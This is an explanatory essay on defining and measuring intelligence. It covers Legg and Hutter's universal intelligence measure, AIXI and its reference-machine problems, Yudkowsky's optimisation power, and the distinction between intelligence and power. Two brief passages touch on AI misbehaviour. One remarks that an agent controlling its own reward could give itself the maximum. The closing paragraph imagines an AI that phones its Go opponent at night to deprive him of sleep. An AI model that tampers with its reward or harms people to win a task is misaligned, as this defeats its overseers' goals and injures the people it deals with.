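# What Intelligence Is: Achieving Goals, Modelling the World and Thinking at Length

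## Two views of intelligence and how to compare them

Intelligence is the general ability that people associate with learning, reasoning, planning and solving problems. Alfred Binet devised the first modern test of it in 1905, for French schoolchildren, and researchers have since looked for it in animals and machines. They have never agreed on what it is. The disagreement does limited harm when comparing people, because the standard tests give stable scores that predict success at school, but it is harder to ignore when comparing things as different as a person, a crow and a computer program. Skill at arithmetic, for example, once looked like a clear mark of intelligence, but a pocket calculator now does arithmetic better than anyone.

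Much of the disagreement is about whether intelligence lies only in what an agent (a person, an animal, a program or anything else that acts) achieves, or also in the thinking behind the achievement. Suppose that two agents work through the same thousand problems. One spends an hour on each, making plans, working out the likely result of each plan and rejecting most of them. The other answers at once. Both get the same nine hundred right, and they would go on matching each other on any further problems. Are they equally intelligent? Many people would call the quick agent more intelligent until they began to suspect that it had memorised the answers, and then they would choose the slow one.

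On the effectiveness view, intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals across many situations, by whatever means, so the two agents are equally intelligent. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, call their version of this view "unabashedly functional". They accept that reasoning, planning and abstract thought help people reach their goals, but they treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities. Other capacities, including some humans lack, might produce the same effect.

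On the process view, intelligence depends at least partly on the kind of thinking that produces the results, so two systems with equal scores may not be equally intelligent. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) defend a strong form of this view, in which intelligence consists in the activity of attempting, failing and revising, and a finished proof or painting is only its product. They build on a distinction that the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew some forty years ago. Two systems are weakly equivalent when they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent when they also follow the same steps using the same basic operations. Hardly any computer could be strongly equivalent to a brain by that standard, so Richardson and colleagues relax it. For them, two systems are strongly equivalent to the extent that they share seven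 features of process, including repeated trial and revision, returning to the same material over time, tolerating uncertainty and judging which problems are worth solving.

The two agents in the example are weakly equivalent. Whether they are strongly equivalent depends on what goes on inside them. The slow one would not necessarily count as intelligent on this view, since an hour of mechanically listing options would arguably show few of the seven features. The view also allows for non-human intelligence. Richardson and colleagues find the same cycle of trial and revision in a honeybee swarm choosing a nest site, where scouts recruit for rival sites and send stop signals against each other until the evidence favours one.

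### What existing definitions name

Ordinary and expert usage supports both views. Legg and Hutter gathered about 70 definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007): 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some mention only success. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, defined intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems", and the psychologist Robert Sternberg defines it as skill in getting what one wants from life within one's own society. Others mention only thinking. Lewis Terman, who adapted Binet's test for English speakers, wrote of "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", and the Wordsmyth dictionary lists learning, reasoning and understanding. Many mention both. David Wechsler, who created widely used intelligence tests, described an ability to "act purposefully, think rationally,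 and deal effectively with the environment".

The split follows profession surprisingly closely. Of the 18 dictionary and group definitions, 13 mention reasoning, understanding, comprehension or thinking. None of the 18 definitions from AI researchers mentions any of these, and nearly all of them concern goals, problems or adaptation.

Legg and Hutter draw their own definition from the collection: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They argue that learning and understanding are implicit in this definition, because an agent without them would fail in too many environments. That is a reasonable prediction about which agents succeed, but it does not show that people who included "think rationally" in a definition meant it only as a means to success. Wechsler listed it separately from dealing effectively with the environment. A survey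 of usage cannot settle which view is right, because people use the word both ways.

The same division has carried over into arguments about artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with abilities as broad as a person's. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) presents the whole debate as a conflict between a process-centred view and a performance-centred one, and favours process. Its strongest example of the opposing side is an article in *Nature* by Chen and colleagues (a different Chen from the philosopher discussed below). They argue that the most capable language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence, and that performance should decide the question even though nobody can explain in detail how the models acquired their abilities.

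### The terms of the dispute

Legg and Hutter define intelligence in terms of an agent, environments and goals, which *Universal Intelligence* illustrates with a small game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle the player guesses whether they will show zero, one or two heads. The player wins both coins for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment, the world in which the agent acts. A goal is a result that the agent tries to bring about. Legg and Hutter express it through a reward, a number that the agent receives from the environment and that indicates how good its present situation is. In this game, the reward is one dollar or nothing. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter use rewards because most agents cannot follow spoken instructions,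 which is also why trainers give dogs treats.

A policy is a rule that determines an agent's next action from its goal and what it has observed. With two fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to guess "one" in every round. A more elaborate agent could keep a tally of the results and change its guess if the coins looked biased. Such an agent has a world model, which is information in the agent from which the consequences of its actions can be predicted. Here, the agent can use the tally to work out how often each guess will be right.

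While the coins are fair, the two players earn about the same. If the coins are loaded so that each lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81 per cent of the time and exactly one head only 18 per cent, so the player who always guesses "one" falls far behind. The words "wide range of environments" are therefore essential to the effectiveness view, because a difference in thinking that doesn't affect results in one environment will often affect them in another. (Legg and Hutter's formal measure, universal intelligence, combines an agent's results over all the environments that a computer could simulate.) The puzzle of the two agents is hardest when the difference never affects any result, as with an imaginary machine that holds a stored answer for every situation it could meet.

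Deliberation is the computation an agent performs between receiving a problem and acting on it. Search is deliberation in which the agent generates possible courses of action and compares their predicted results, as a chess player does when she tries out moves in her head. Some deliberation, such as adding up a column of figures, involves no search.

Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, have made deliberation easier to measure. They read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and many recent models write at length before they answer. This preliminary text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and counting its tokens gives a rough measure of how much deliberation took place. But Richardson and colleagues, drawing on earlier experiments, regard traces as a partial and unreliable record of the computation that led to the answer. Anyone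 who holds the process view therefore needs better evidence than a long trace that looks thoughtful.

People often call good thinking "deep", and the word has at least three technical meanings that are easy to run together:

- Goal depth is the number of sub-goals that an agent must reach in sequence. Someone who wants to work abroad may have to learn the language, then pass an examination, then obtain a visa.
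- Search depth is the number of steps that an agent looks ahead. By Legg and Hutter's reckoning, five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe and too few for chess.
- Layer depth is the position of a layer in a neural network, a program that passes its input through a stack of simple processing stages. "Deep learning" takes its name from the height of that stack.

These can vary independently. A cook who follows a long recipe reaches twenty sub-goals in order but may never look beyond the next line. A network with a hundred layers can label a photograph in a single pass, without any search. A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens while going over the same step repeatedly.

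### How to judge a definition

Even if people use the word "intelligence" in different ways, some definitions of it can be better than others. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same problem with "probability" and proposed what he called explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that scientists can use. Because the everyday concept is vague, there is nothing exact for the new one to match, so Carnap thought it made little sense to ask whether an explication is right or wrong. We can still ask whether it is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than a rival. For example, "fish" once covered roughly everything that lived in the sea, including whales. Zoologists narrowed the concept, which made it no truer but let them make far more general statements about the animals it covered.

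Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applied Carnap's four criteria to intelligence, following earlier work by the AI researcher Pei Wang. The first is similarity to ordinary use. Defining intelligence as speed over 100 metres would be exact but would fail this criterion, because nobody uses the word that way. The second is exactness, on which Chen faults the Cambridge Dictionary for explaining intelligence through "understand", which is about as unclear as "intelligence" itself. He adds that the key words should mean the same thing for people and machines, which "memory", for example, does not. The third is fruitfulness, a concept's usefulness for stating general laws. As signs of it, Chen considers whether researchers can test for the property at reasonable cost and whether those who do well on the test also do well in similar situations outside it. The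 fourth, simplicity, serves mainly to choose between definitions that are otherwise about equally good. The criteria can conflict, and Chen rejects any definition that does badly on even one of them.

The effectiveness view is exact and simple because it requires no account of what thinking is. Legg and Hutter make this point against Terman, objecting that his "abstract thinking" only replaces one phrase that needs defining with another. The process view is arguably more similar to dictionary definitions. It is not yet clear which view is more fruitful. A process definition would be fruitful if knowing how an agent thinks helped to predict how well it will do on problems it has not yet been given, and that is partly a question for experiment.

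The word "intelligence" may cover two concepts, as Carnap concluded "probability" does. He found that people used "probability" for both the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as a capacity, whereas Richardson and colleagues say explicitly that they mean an activity and not a stored competence. Part of the disagreement may therefore be verbal. Some disagreement remains, though, because both sides want to say which of two systems is more intelligent, and they can give opposite answers about the same pair.

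Chen compares six definitions of intelligence: performance on IQ tests, the ability to solve complex problems, reward maximisation, adaptation to the environment, learning efficiency, and the ability to predict. He places Legg and Hutter's definition under adaptation and finds that category too broad, since tardigrades withstand freezing and some viruses infect many species. The objection seems fair against adaptation alone, but weaker against a definition that requires achieving many different goals, which a tardigrade does not obviously do. Chen's remarks on reward are more central to the dispute. He points out that a child who waits and so receives more marshmallows may have foreseen the gain or may simply have been lucky, and that an observer cannot tell which from the number of marshmallows.

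Chen's own proposal, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, is that intelligence is "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". The benefit has to come from the prediction, not from luck, and to that extent Chen sides with the process view. He also divides prediction into two kinds that resemble the two agents in the example. Spontaneous prediction is slow and needs no outside trigger, as when someone plans a route or forms a hypothesis. Reactive prediction is fast and relies on recognising patterns, as when a pedestrian jumps clear of a truck. Chen counts both as part of intelligence but does not think reactive prediction is enough. He thinks current AI mainly predicts reactively, and he concludes that the AI agents now in wide commercial use are not yet intelligent.

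That verdict fits an image classifier much better than it fits systems that plan, use tools and revise their work over many steps. The proposal is also less exact than Chen claims. He defends its exactness mostly by saying that it resembles human prediction, which is a point about similarity, and he concedes that what counts as a benefit depends partly on the observer's opinion. Still, his definition clearly differs from Legg and Hutter's, since an agent that succeeded everywhere without predicting anything would have no intelligence on his definition and a great deal on theirs.

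## Scoring an agent by the goals it achieves

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), reduces an agent's results in many environments to a single number. To define it, they had to decide how an agent and an environment interact, how to express goals, how to add up success over time, which environments to include and how much weight to give each. Most of the measure's problems come from the choice of weights.

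### Reward and time

In each round, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action from a finite list. The history is the record of all observations, rewards and actions so far. An agent, written π, is anything that fixes the probability of each possible next action given the history, and an environment, written μ, is anything that does the same for the next observation and reward. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent chooses its actions, so π could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

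Reward allows one framework to cover every goal, whereas an agent with a built-in goal would have only that one. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, explain that an agent's goal is fixed in a narrow sense, since it always seeks reward, but flexible in a broader one, because the environment determines what earns reward. One environment might reward winning at chess and another solving a puzzle, so a designer can change an agent's goal by specifying a different environment. Legg and Hutter concede that placing reward in the environment is slightly artificial, because real environments don't supply rewards. The pain of touching something hot, for example, comes from the body's own interpretation of what has happened. But they keep reward outside the agent because an agent in charge of its own reward could give itself the maximum.

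When we score agents by their total reward, which one is better can depend on how much weight we give later rewards. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another experiments for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640 and is ahead from then on.

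AI researchers usually multiply future rewards by a fixed factor for each round of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds away. An agent using this factor has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and whatever the factor, some task will require planning further ahead. Each factor would also give a different measure of intelligence, and Legg and Hutter wanted just one. They therefore admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, which makes the preference for early or late reward part of each environment. The value V(μ,π), which lies between 0 and 1, is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, averaging over chance.

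### Which environments count, and how much

Legg and Hutter replace the "wide range of environments" in their informal definition with the set of all environments whose probabilities a program can calculate. This includes random environments, because a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though it cannot predict the result. They exclude all other environments because nobody could use a computer to test an agent in them, and because most would have little structure for an agent to learn. They point out that no known law of physics falls outside the set.

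The set is still infinite, so its members cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter make the weights fall as complexity rises, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test, although the four numbers don't rule it out. Giving simple environments more weight raises the scores of agents that favour simple explanations.

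Legg and Hutter's measure rewards sensible choices only on average, as they illustrate with a game. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one, handing over the note for every "Yes". After twelve rounds a sensible player will say "Yes" again, not knowing that the questioner shoots anyone who says it in round thirteen. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter still call "Yes" the intelligent answer. Their measure can be consistent with this because it gives less weight to games that take longer to describe, and a deadly exception in round thirteen generally makes the description longer. A choice that succeeds only by luck in one odd environment therefore adds very little to an agent's overall score, which brings the effectiveness view closer to the process view.

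Legg and Hutter measure complexity using Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long random string has high complexity because usually no program that produces it is much shorter than the string itself. K(μ) is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that describes environment μ. To run these programs, they choose a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and call it the reference machine.

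Each environment then has the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so every additional bit of complexity halves the weight, because a bit has two possible values. Someone who wrote a program by tossing a coin for each bit would produce a particular ten-bit program once in 1,024 attempts on average. A complex environment can still be easy, since it may give full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the world, regardless of how complicated the best plan of action is.

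The whole measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

where the sum runs over every environment in the set. The weights add up to no more than 1, so Υ also lies between 0 and 1.

A toy example shows what the weights do. It includes only three environments from the infinite sum, so the totals are not real values of Υ.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
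| First | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Third | 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.116 | 0.095 |

A scores higher, even though B is perfect in two environments where A nearly fails. With equal weights, A would average 0.37 and B 0.83. The third environment hardly affects either score, because it has 1/128 of the weight of the first.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula's preference for simplicity. The weights do have to be uneven in some way, though, because according to the "no free lunch" theorem, all search methods do equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem. Some critics cite this theorem against Υ, but Legg and Hutter reply that it does not apply because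 their weights are uneven.

### How simple agents rank

Legg and Hutter check that the measure puts some simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low, because it can only play chess and the rules of chess take many bits to describe. It ranks below an agent that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought after each observation, then picks the action with the highest reward nine times out of ten. An agent whose table covers the last two rounds scores higher still. For example, it can learn to alternate between two actions in an environment that gives reward only for a change of action.

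Looking ahead also raises an agent's universal intelligence, but only through the extra reward it brings. In an environment modelled on a playground slide, the agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom and none for climbing, but sliding down in the next round brings more than five times the reward of two rounds of rest. An agent that considers only its next reward stays at the bottom, apart from the occasional random move, while one that adds up its next two rewards climbs.

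These comparisons are informal arguments that one agent will do better than another in most environments. Legg and Hutter admit that for more complicated agents, it is usually hard to tell which would score higher. They leave open how well a person would do, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

### AIXI and the limits of computation

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI. Hutter had already defined it, and he and Legg derived universal intelligence from that work. In each round, AIXI gives every environment in the set a probability, starting from the weight 2^(−K) and adjusting for how well that environment accounts for the history. It then works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. In the toy example, AIXI would start by treating the 3-bit environment as four times as likely as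 the 5-bit one, then revise those odds as observations and rewards came in.

Nobody could run AIXI, because it depends on K. Calculating K means finding the shortest program that gives a certain output. No general method can do this, because some shorter program may still be running, and no method can determine in every case whether a running program will ever stop. Υ also depends on K, so nobody can compute it exactly either. Even if K were available, working through all possible futures would be infeasible.

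Some uncomputable quantities are still "limit computable", meaning that a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not even limit computable. They also found a limit computable version, which accepts actions whose expected reward is within a small margin of the best.

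Legg and Hutter defend their uncomputable score, Υ, by comparing it with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern, although nobody can check for every pattern. If they had defined it as one that passes a particular list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, Legg and Hutter treat Υ as a definition that practical tests can only approximate. A tester might generate environments at random, run the agent in each and weight the results by program length.

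José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, a usable test based on a relative of Υ, asks people or programs to continue series such as "a, d, g, j". It grades each problem by a version of complexity that is computable because it also counts running time. Legg and Hutter object that the test covers only prediction, whereas an agent in the world also has to act. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which concerns energy use, replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. This is practical, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights, which Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid.

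### What the score leaves out

The formula doesn't refer to what happens inside the agent or to how much computing it does. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give a precise example, using a version of Υ that discounts future rewards. Their agent has a table that stores AIXI's action for every possible history up to some number of rounds. It follows the table for those rounds and can do anything afterwards. If the table covers enough rounds, the agent's score is as close to AIXI's as we like. The agent works like the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds a conversation by looking up stored replies.

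Legg and Hutter leave an agent's inner workings out of their definition partly to keep it simple and let it apply to anything. They also want to build useful machines, and they judge a machine by how well it works. Any understanding that improves an agent's results in some environment already counts towards its Υ score, and they are not sure what "understanding" would mean if it made no difference to results anywhere.

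Legg and Hutter also argue that a definition of intelligence should leave out limits on computing resources. Others, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, defined intelligence as the best use of limited resources. Legg and Hutter answer that if limits on computing are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition doesn't need to mention them. And if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent because they used so much computation. People also wouldn't consider a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. Some researchers would divide success by the resources used, but Legg and Hutter treat efficiency as a separate quantity that is well worth improving.

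The first part of that argument is weaker than it looks. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the next round begins only when the agent has acted, so an agent that needs a century for each move gets the same score as one that needs a second. Real environments seldom wait for the agent, so the framework removes some of the limits that supposedly need no mention. Υ does reflect how quickly an agent learns, measured in rounds.

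Hutter has also defined a bounded agent, AIXItl, which *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) contrasts with Υ on this point. AIXItl limits the length of the programs it may consider as policies and the computing time per round. These limits change the agent but not the measure. Bounded optimality instead changes the measure, by judging an agent against the best program that its machine could run in the time available.

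### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the machine that runs it. For K this usually matters little. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translating program, or compiler, so switching machines lengthens a description by no more than the length of that compiler. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a ten-bit compiler can change a weight about a thousandfold. In the toy example, if a different machine needed 5 bits for the first environment and 3 for the second, A's score would fall to about 0.041 and B's would rise to about 0.142, making B the more intelligent.

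Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that rankings could change in this way. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple, and they thought the order of their example agents was fairly stable under "natural" choices of machine. In 2015, Leike and Hutter showed how bad an unnatural choice could be.

Leike and Hutter's main method starts with any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing. They define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They call this permanent zero "hell". They then construct a universal machine on which this environment has a very short description and every other environment has a somewhat longer one. AIXI, with its weights taken from that machine, begins almost certain that departing from the policy leads to hell, so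 it departs only if it expects almost no reward from following the policy. It never discovers that departing would not lead to hell, because the environment with hell looks exactly like the normal ones until the agent departs.

An AIXI that uses such a machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original measure. One can also leave AIXI unchanged and rig the measure against it, by choosing a machine that puts nearly all the weight on a single environment, in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. AIXI then scores almost 0, while an agent with a different first action scores almost 1. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective", although Hutter and Legg had listed objectivity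 among its merits.

A poor choice of reference machine does not harm prediction in the same way. Solomonoff induction, a method Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, predicts the next item in a series by weighting hypotheses much as AIXI does. The predictor receives the next item whatever it predicted, so when the series follows a fixed rule, a poor choice of machine adds only a limited number of mistakes. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a similar result for predictors that learn to approximate the method. The guarantee keeps its form when the reference machine changes, but its constants may be large because they grow exponentially with the length of the compiler between the two machines.

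An agent that acts sees only the consequences of its own actions, so an early bias can last forever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that AIXI can have no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter describe a task in which the agent earns reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly. If the threat enforces a policy that gets only every third digit right, AIXI will do worse than someone guessing by coin toss, unless it cares only about its next reward.

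Several researchers have looked for a principled way to exclude rigged machines. Markus Müller tried to weight each universal machine by how easily the others could imitate it, but the stable set of weights he sought does not exist. Another proposal is to accept only machines with short compilers to and from some ordinary machine. Somebody still has to choose the ordinary machine, and Leike and Hutter's figures suggest that this test would exclude less than one might hope. If their threatened agent obeys whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the rigged machine needs only about ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The compiler in the other direction is not much longer than a description of the ordinary machine and the enforced policy, which can be as short as "do nothing".

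Other repairs are more modest. Legg and Joel Veness proposed a symmetrical choice of weights that gives an agent acting at random a score of exactly one half, but this doesn't settle how other agents rank. Peter Sunehag and Hutter studied how to improve an initial machine by giving useful programs short descriptions, but the initial machine still has to be chosen. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers what it calls a partial answer. If some classes of universal machine are especially good for induction, those classes cannot allow arbitrary weights. This narrows the choice but does not identify a particular machine.

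One can also repair the agent by making it explore. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp, whose average shortfall from the best reward still available to it shrinks towards zero on any reference machine. But this standard allows the agent to fall into a trap from which even the best policy gets little reward, and to meet it the agent must try actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose a lot of reward. Υ still depends on the reference machine as much as before. Many theorists simply pick a machine, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) does.

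None of this shows that two reasonable machines would rank real agents very differently. Legg and Hutter's expectation may well be right, but it is hard to prove while nobody can say exactly what makes a machine natural. Dropping the weights would not help. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy has a rival that does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. For any two policies that behave differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second. Any overall ranking must therefore come from the weights, which depend on the machine.

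### Optimisation power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure that involves no sum over environments. His post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts from a single result and asks how small a target the agent hit. List all the possible outcomes in order of the agent's preference, and work out what share of them are at least as good as the one it reached. Its optimisation power is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share:

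optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

An agent that gets the single best outcome out of 1,048,576 exerts 20 bits of optimisation power, because 1,048,576 is 2^20. Getting the second-best outcome out of eight takes 2 bits, since two of the eight outcomes, or one in four, are at least that good. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. The bits measure how surprising the result would be if nothing were aiming at it, not the length of a program.

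The calculation requires knowing what the agent wants, and almost any outcome could look like success if the agent wanted it. Any run of thirty coin tosses is a perfect result for someone who wanted exactly that run. Yudkowsky proposes crediting a system with goals only when this improves predictions enough to justify the added assumption. If we know that a coin always lands heads, we can already predict every toss, so assuming that the coin wants to land heads adds nothing.

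The score also depends on how one counts outcomes. If the possible outcomes are "open" and "shut", opening a door scores 1 bit. If "shut" is split into "closed", "locked" and "bolted", opening it scores 2 bits. Yudkowsky allows for this by requiring a "measure" on the outcomes, a rule for how much each one counts, but he does not supply one for every case. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default distribution, the probabilities that the outcomes would have if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Suppose again that an agent reaches the second-best of eight outcomes. If one of the best two would have happened half the time anyway, the agent scores only 1 bit. If one of them would have happened only once in 1,024 times, it scores 10 bits.

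This is more sensible than counting, but the default may be hard to find. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observed that it is easy to get a taco in Berkeley and hard in a desert. Stating the default probabilities requires already knowing a good deal about which results are hard to bring about, which is close to what the measure was for. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested using Solomonoff's weights with a simple reference machine, but optimisation power would then depend on the reference machine too.

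A high score doesn't always mean that the problem was hard. One reader of Yudkowsky's post compared two tasks that each require ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code can produce either string. In the second, the digits must form an audio file of a pleasant song. Many more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, although writing the song is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people see the pattern immediately. An agent that could only guess at random and learn whether it was right would find the first task harder. That is consistent, but it means that nobody can tell from the number of bits how the agent found its target or how long it searched.

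The measure also doesn't reflect how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes is worth about 0.6 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers measuring each outcome's value relative to the worst one, but rejects the idea because adding a catastrophe that has no chance of happening could make the score arbitrarily low.

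Yudkowsky's post ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". By this definition, an intelligent agent must hit small targets in many fields without using too many resources, so its intelligence is not simply the number of bits of optimization it exerts on one problem.

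## Separating intelligence from power and resources

If intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals, then people who can get almost anything they want should be the most intelligent. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalled giving roughly that definition in conversation. The other person answered that Donald Trump would then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

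The economist Robin Hanson raised this worry in 2008, before Patel's essay. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, he wrote that it was not yet clear how Yudkowsky's idea of intelligence differed from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals.

Patel thinks that power comes mostly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to work together. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government he heads legitimate, not because his brain would outperform everyone else's in isolation. Skill with abstract ideas does not reliably bring power. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel concludes that the benefits of intelligence come largely through groups. He cites the economist Garett Jones's claim that IQ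 predicts a person's income only modestly but a country's success strongly, although the national figures are disputed.

Some readers replied that intelligence can be a strong input to power even if other traits matter too. One asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that power depends equally on four unrelated traits, such as intelligence, charisma, ambition and willingness to take risks, and that each follows a bell curve. In a population of a million, we should expect the most powerful person to have an IQ of about 136, and about 7,500 people to be more intelligent than that person. So even if intelligence matters a great deal, we should expect the most powerful people not to be the most intelligent. But this reply does not rescue the definition, because intelligence can be an input to power only if the two are different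 things.

### Does the objection apply to universal intelligence?

Legg and Hutter's formal measure would not automatically put Stalin first. His career was a single history in one environment, whereas universal intelligence averages over chance outcomes and combines results from all computable environments. The party and the secret police were part of his environment, so to score Stalin himself we would have to test his policy in environments with no party to control, such as the coin-guessing game. His rise from cobbler's son is some evidence that the policy was effective, but mainly in places like revolutionary Russia, and that evidence is weaker because we picked him out for having won.

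The forum post *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* raises the same objection about money. A billion dollars would help its owner achieve goals in a wide range of environments without making them more intelligent. A commenter replied that the money is part of the state of the world, and that an agent's way of choosing actions is all it carries from one environment to the next. In Legg and Hutter's framework, even the agent's body belongs to the environment, so an agent doesn't score higher just for being strong.

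The post's author replied that charisma and strength seem to belong to a person as much as intelligence does, since all three depend on the body. The commenter thought an algorithm could have charisma, in the form of social skills, but could not sensibly be called physically strong. By the end they largely agreed. The formal measure leaves out wealth because of where it draws the line between agent and environment. The informal definition does not mention that line, so Patel's objection is fair against that definition.

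The formal measure still includes some of what Patel calls power. An agent that others trust gets more done. Suspicious partners may place the most trust in an agent that is visibly too dull to cheat them, and that agent would then score higher than a cleverer one.

### Four repairs

Several researchers have proposed definitions that still tie intelligence to achieving goals, but either exclude advantages such as power and resources or count them against the agent. To compare these definitions, suppose that two agents learn to tell diseased leaves from healthy ones in a crop that neither has seen before.

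| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on new photographs | 90% | 90% |
| Time taken | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| Labelled examples used | 100 | 10,000 |
| Money spent | $20 | $500 |

B spent most of its money on a better camera. With A's camera, B would have got only 80 per cent right. If only success on this task matters, the two agents tie.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". To compare two agents under this definition, we give them the same body, tools, wealth and social position, and judge the one whose computation gets better results to be more intelligent. Deep Blue's need for a person to move its pieces does not count against its intelligence, because moving pieces is not part of the computation. In the leaf example, we give both agents the same camera, and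 A gets better results.

McCarthy's definition counts Stalin's cunning as intelligence, but not his police force. It includes only part of charisma, since knowing when to flatter somebody is computation and having a pleasant voice is not. It sets no limit on how much computation an agent may use, so a program could apparently become more intelligent just by moving to a bigger computer.

*“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* suggests a different distinction, which is that intelligence helps an agent choose its plans as well as carry them out, whereas wealth and charisma mainly help with carrying them out. For example, someone who means well but has a harmful plan might drop it if they became more intelligent, while a billion dollars might only help them do the harm faster.

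Yudkowsky ended his post on optimisation power by defining intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, which takes into account the resources an agent uses. In an earlier post, *Optimization*, he recalls a senior AI researcher suggesting that a system's intelligence could be measured by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky objected that these are resources the system uses, and proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used. By that standard he ranks evolution far below human engineers. Evolution produced the butterfly, which no engineer can yet build, but it needed billions of years and a global ecosystem.

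The term "cross-domain" excludes systems that specialise in one domain. The Go program AlphaGo can steer a game towards a win, but only by making legal moves. *General intelligence* contrasts AlphaGo with a general agent that might work out that its human opponent needs sleep, learn how telephones work and ring him in the middle of the night.

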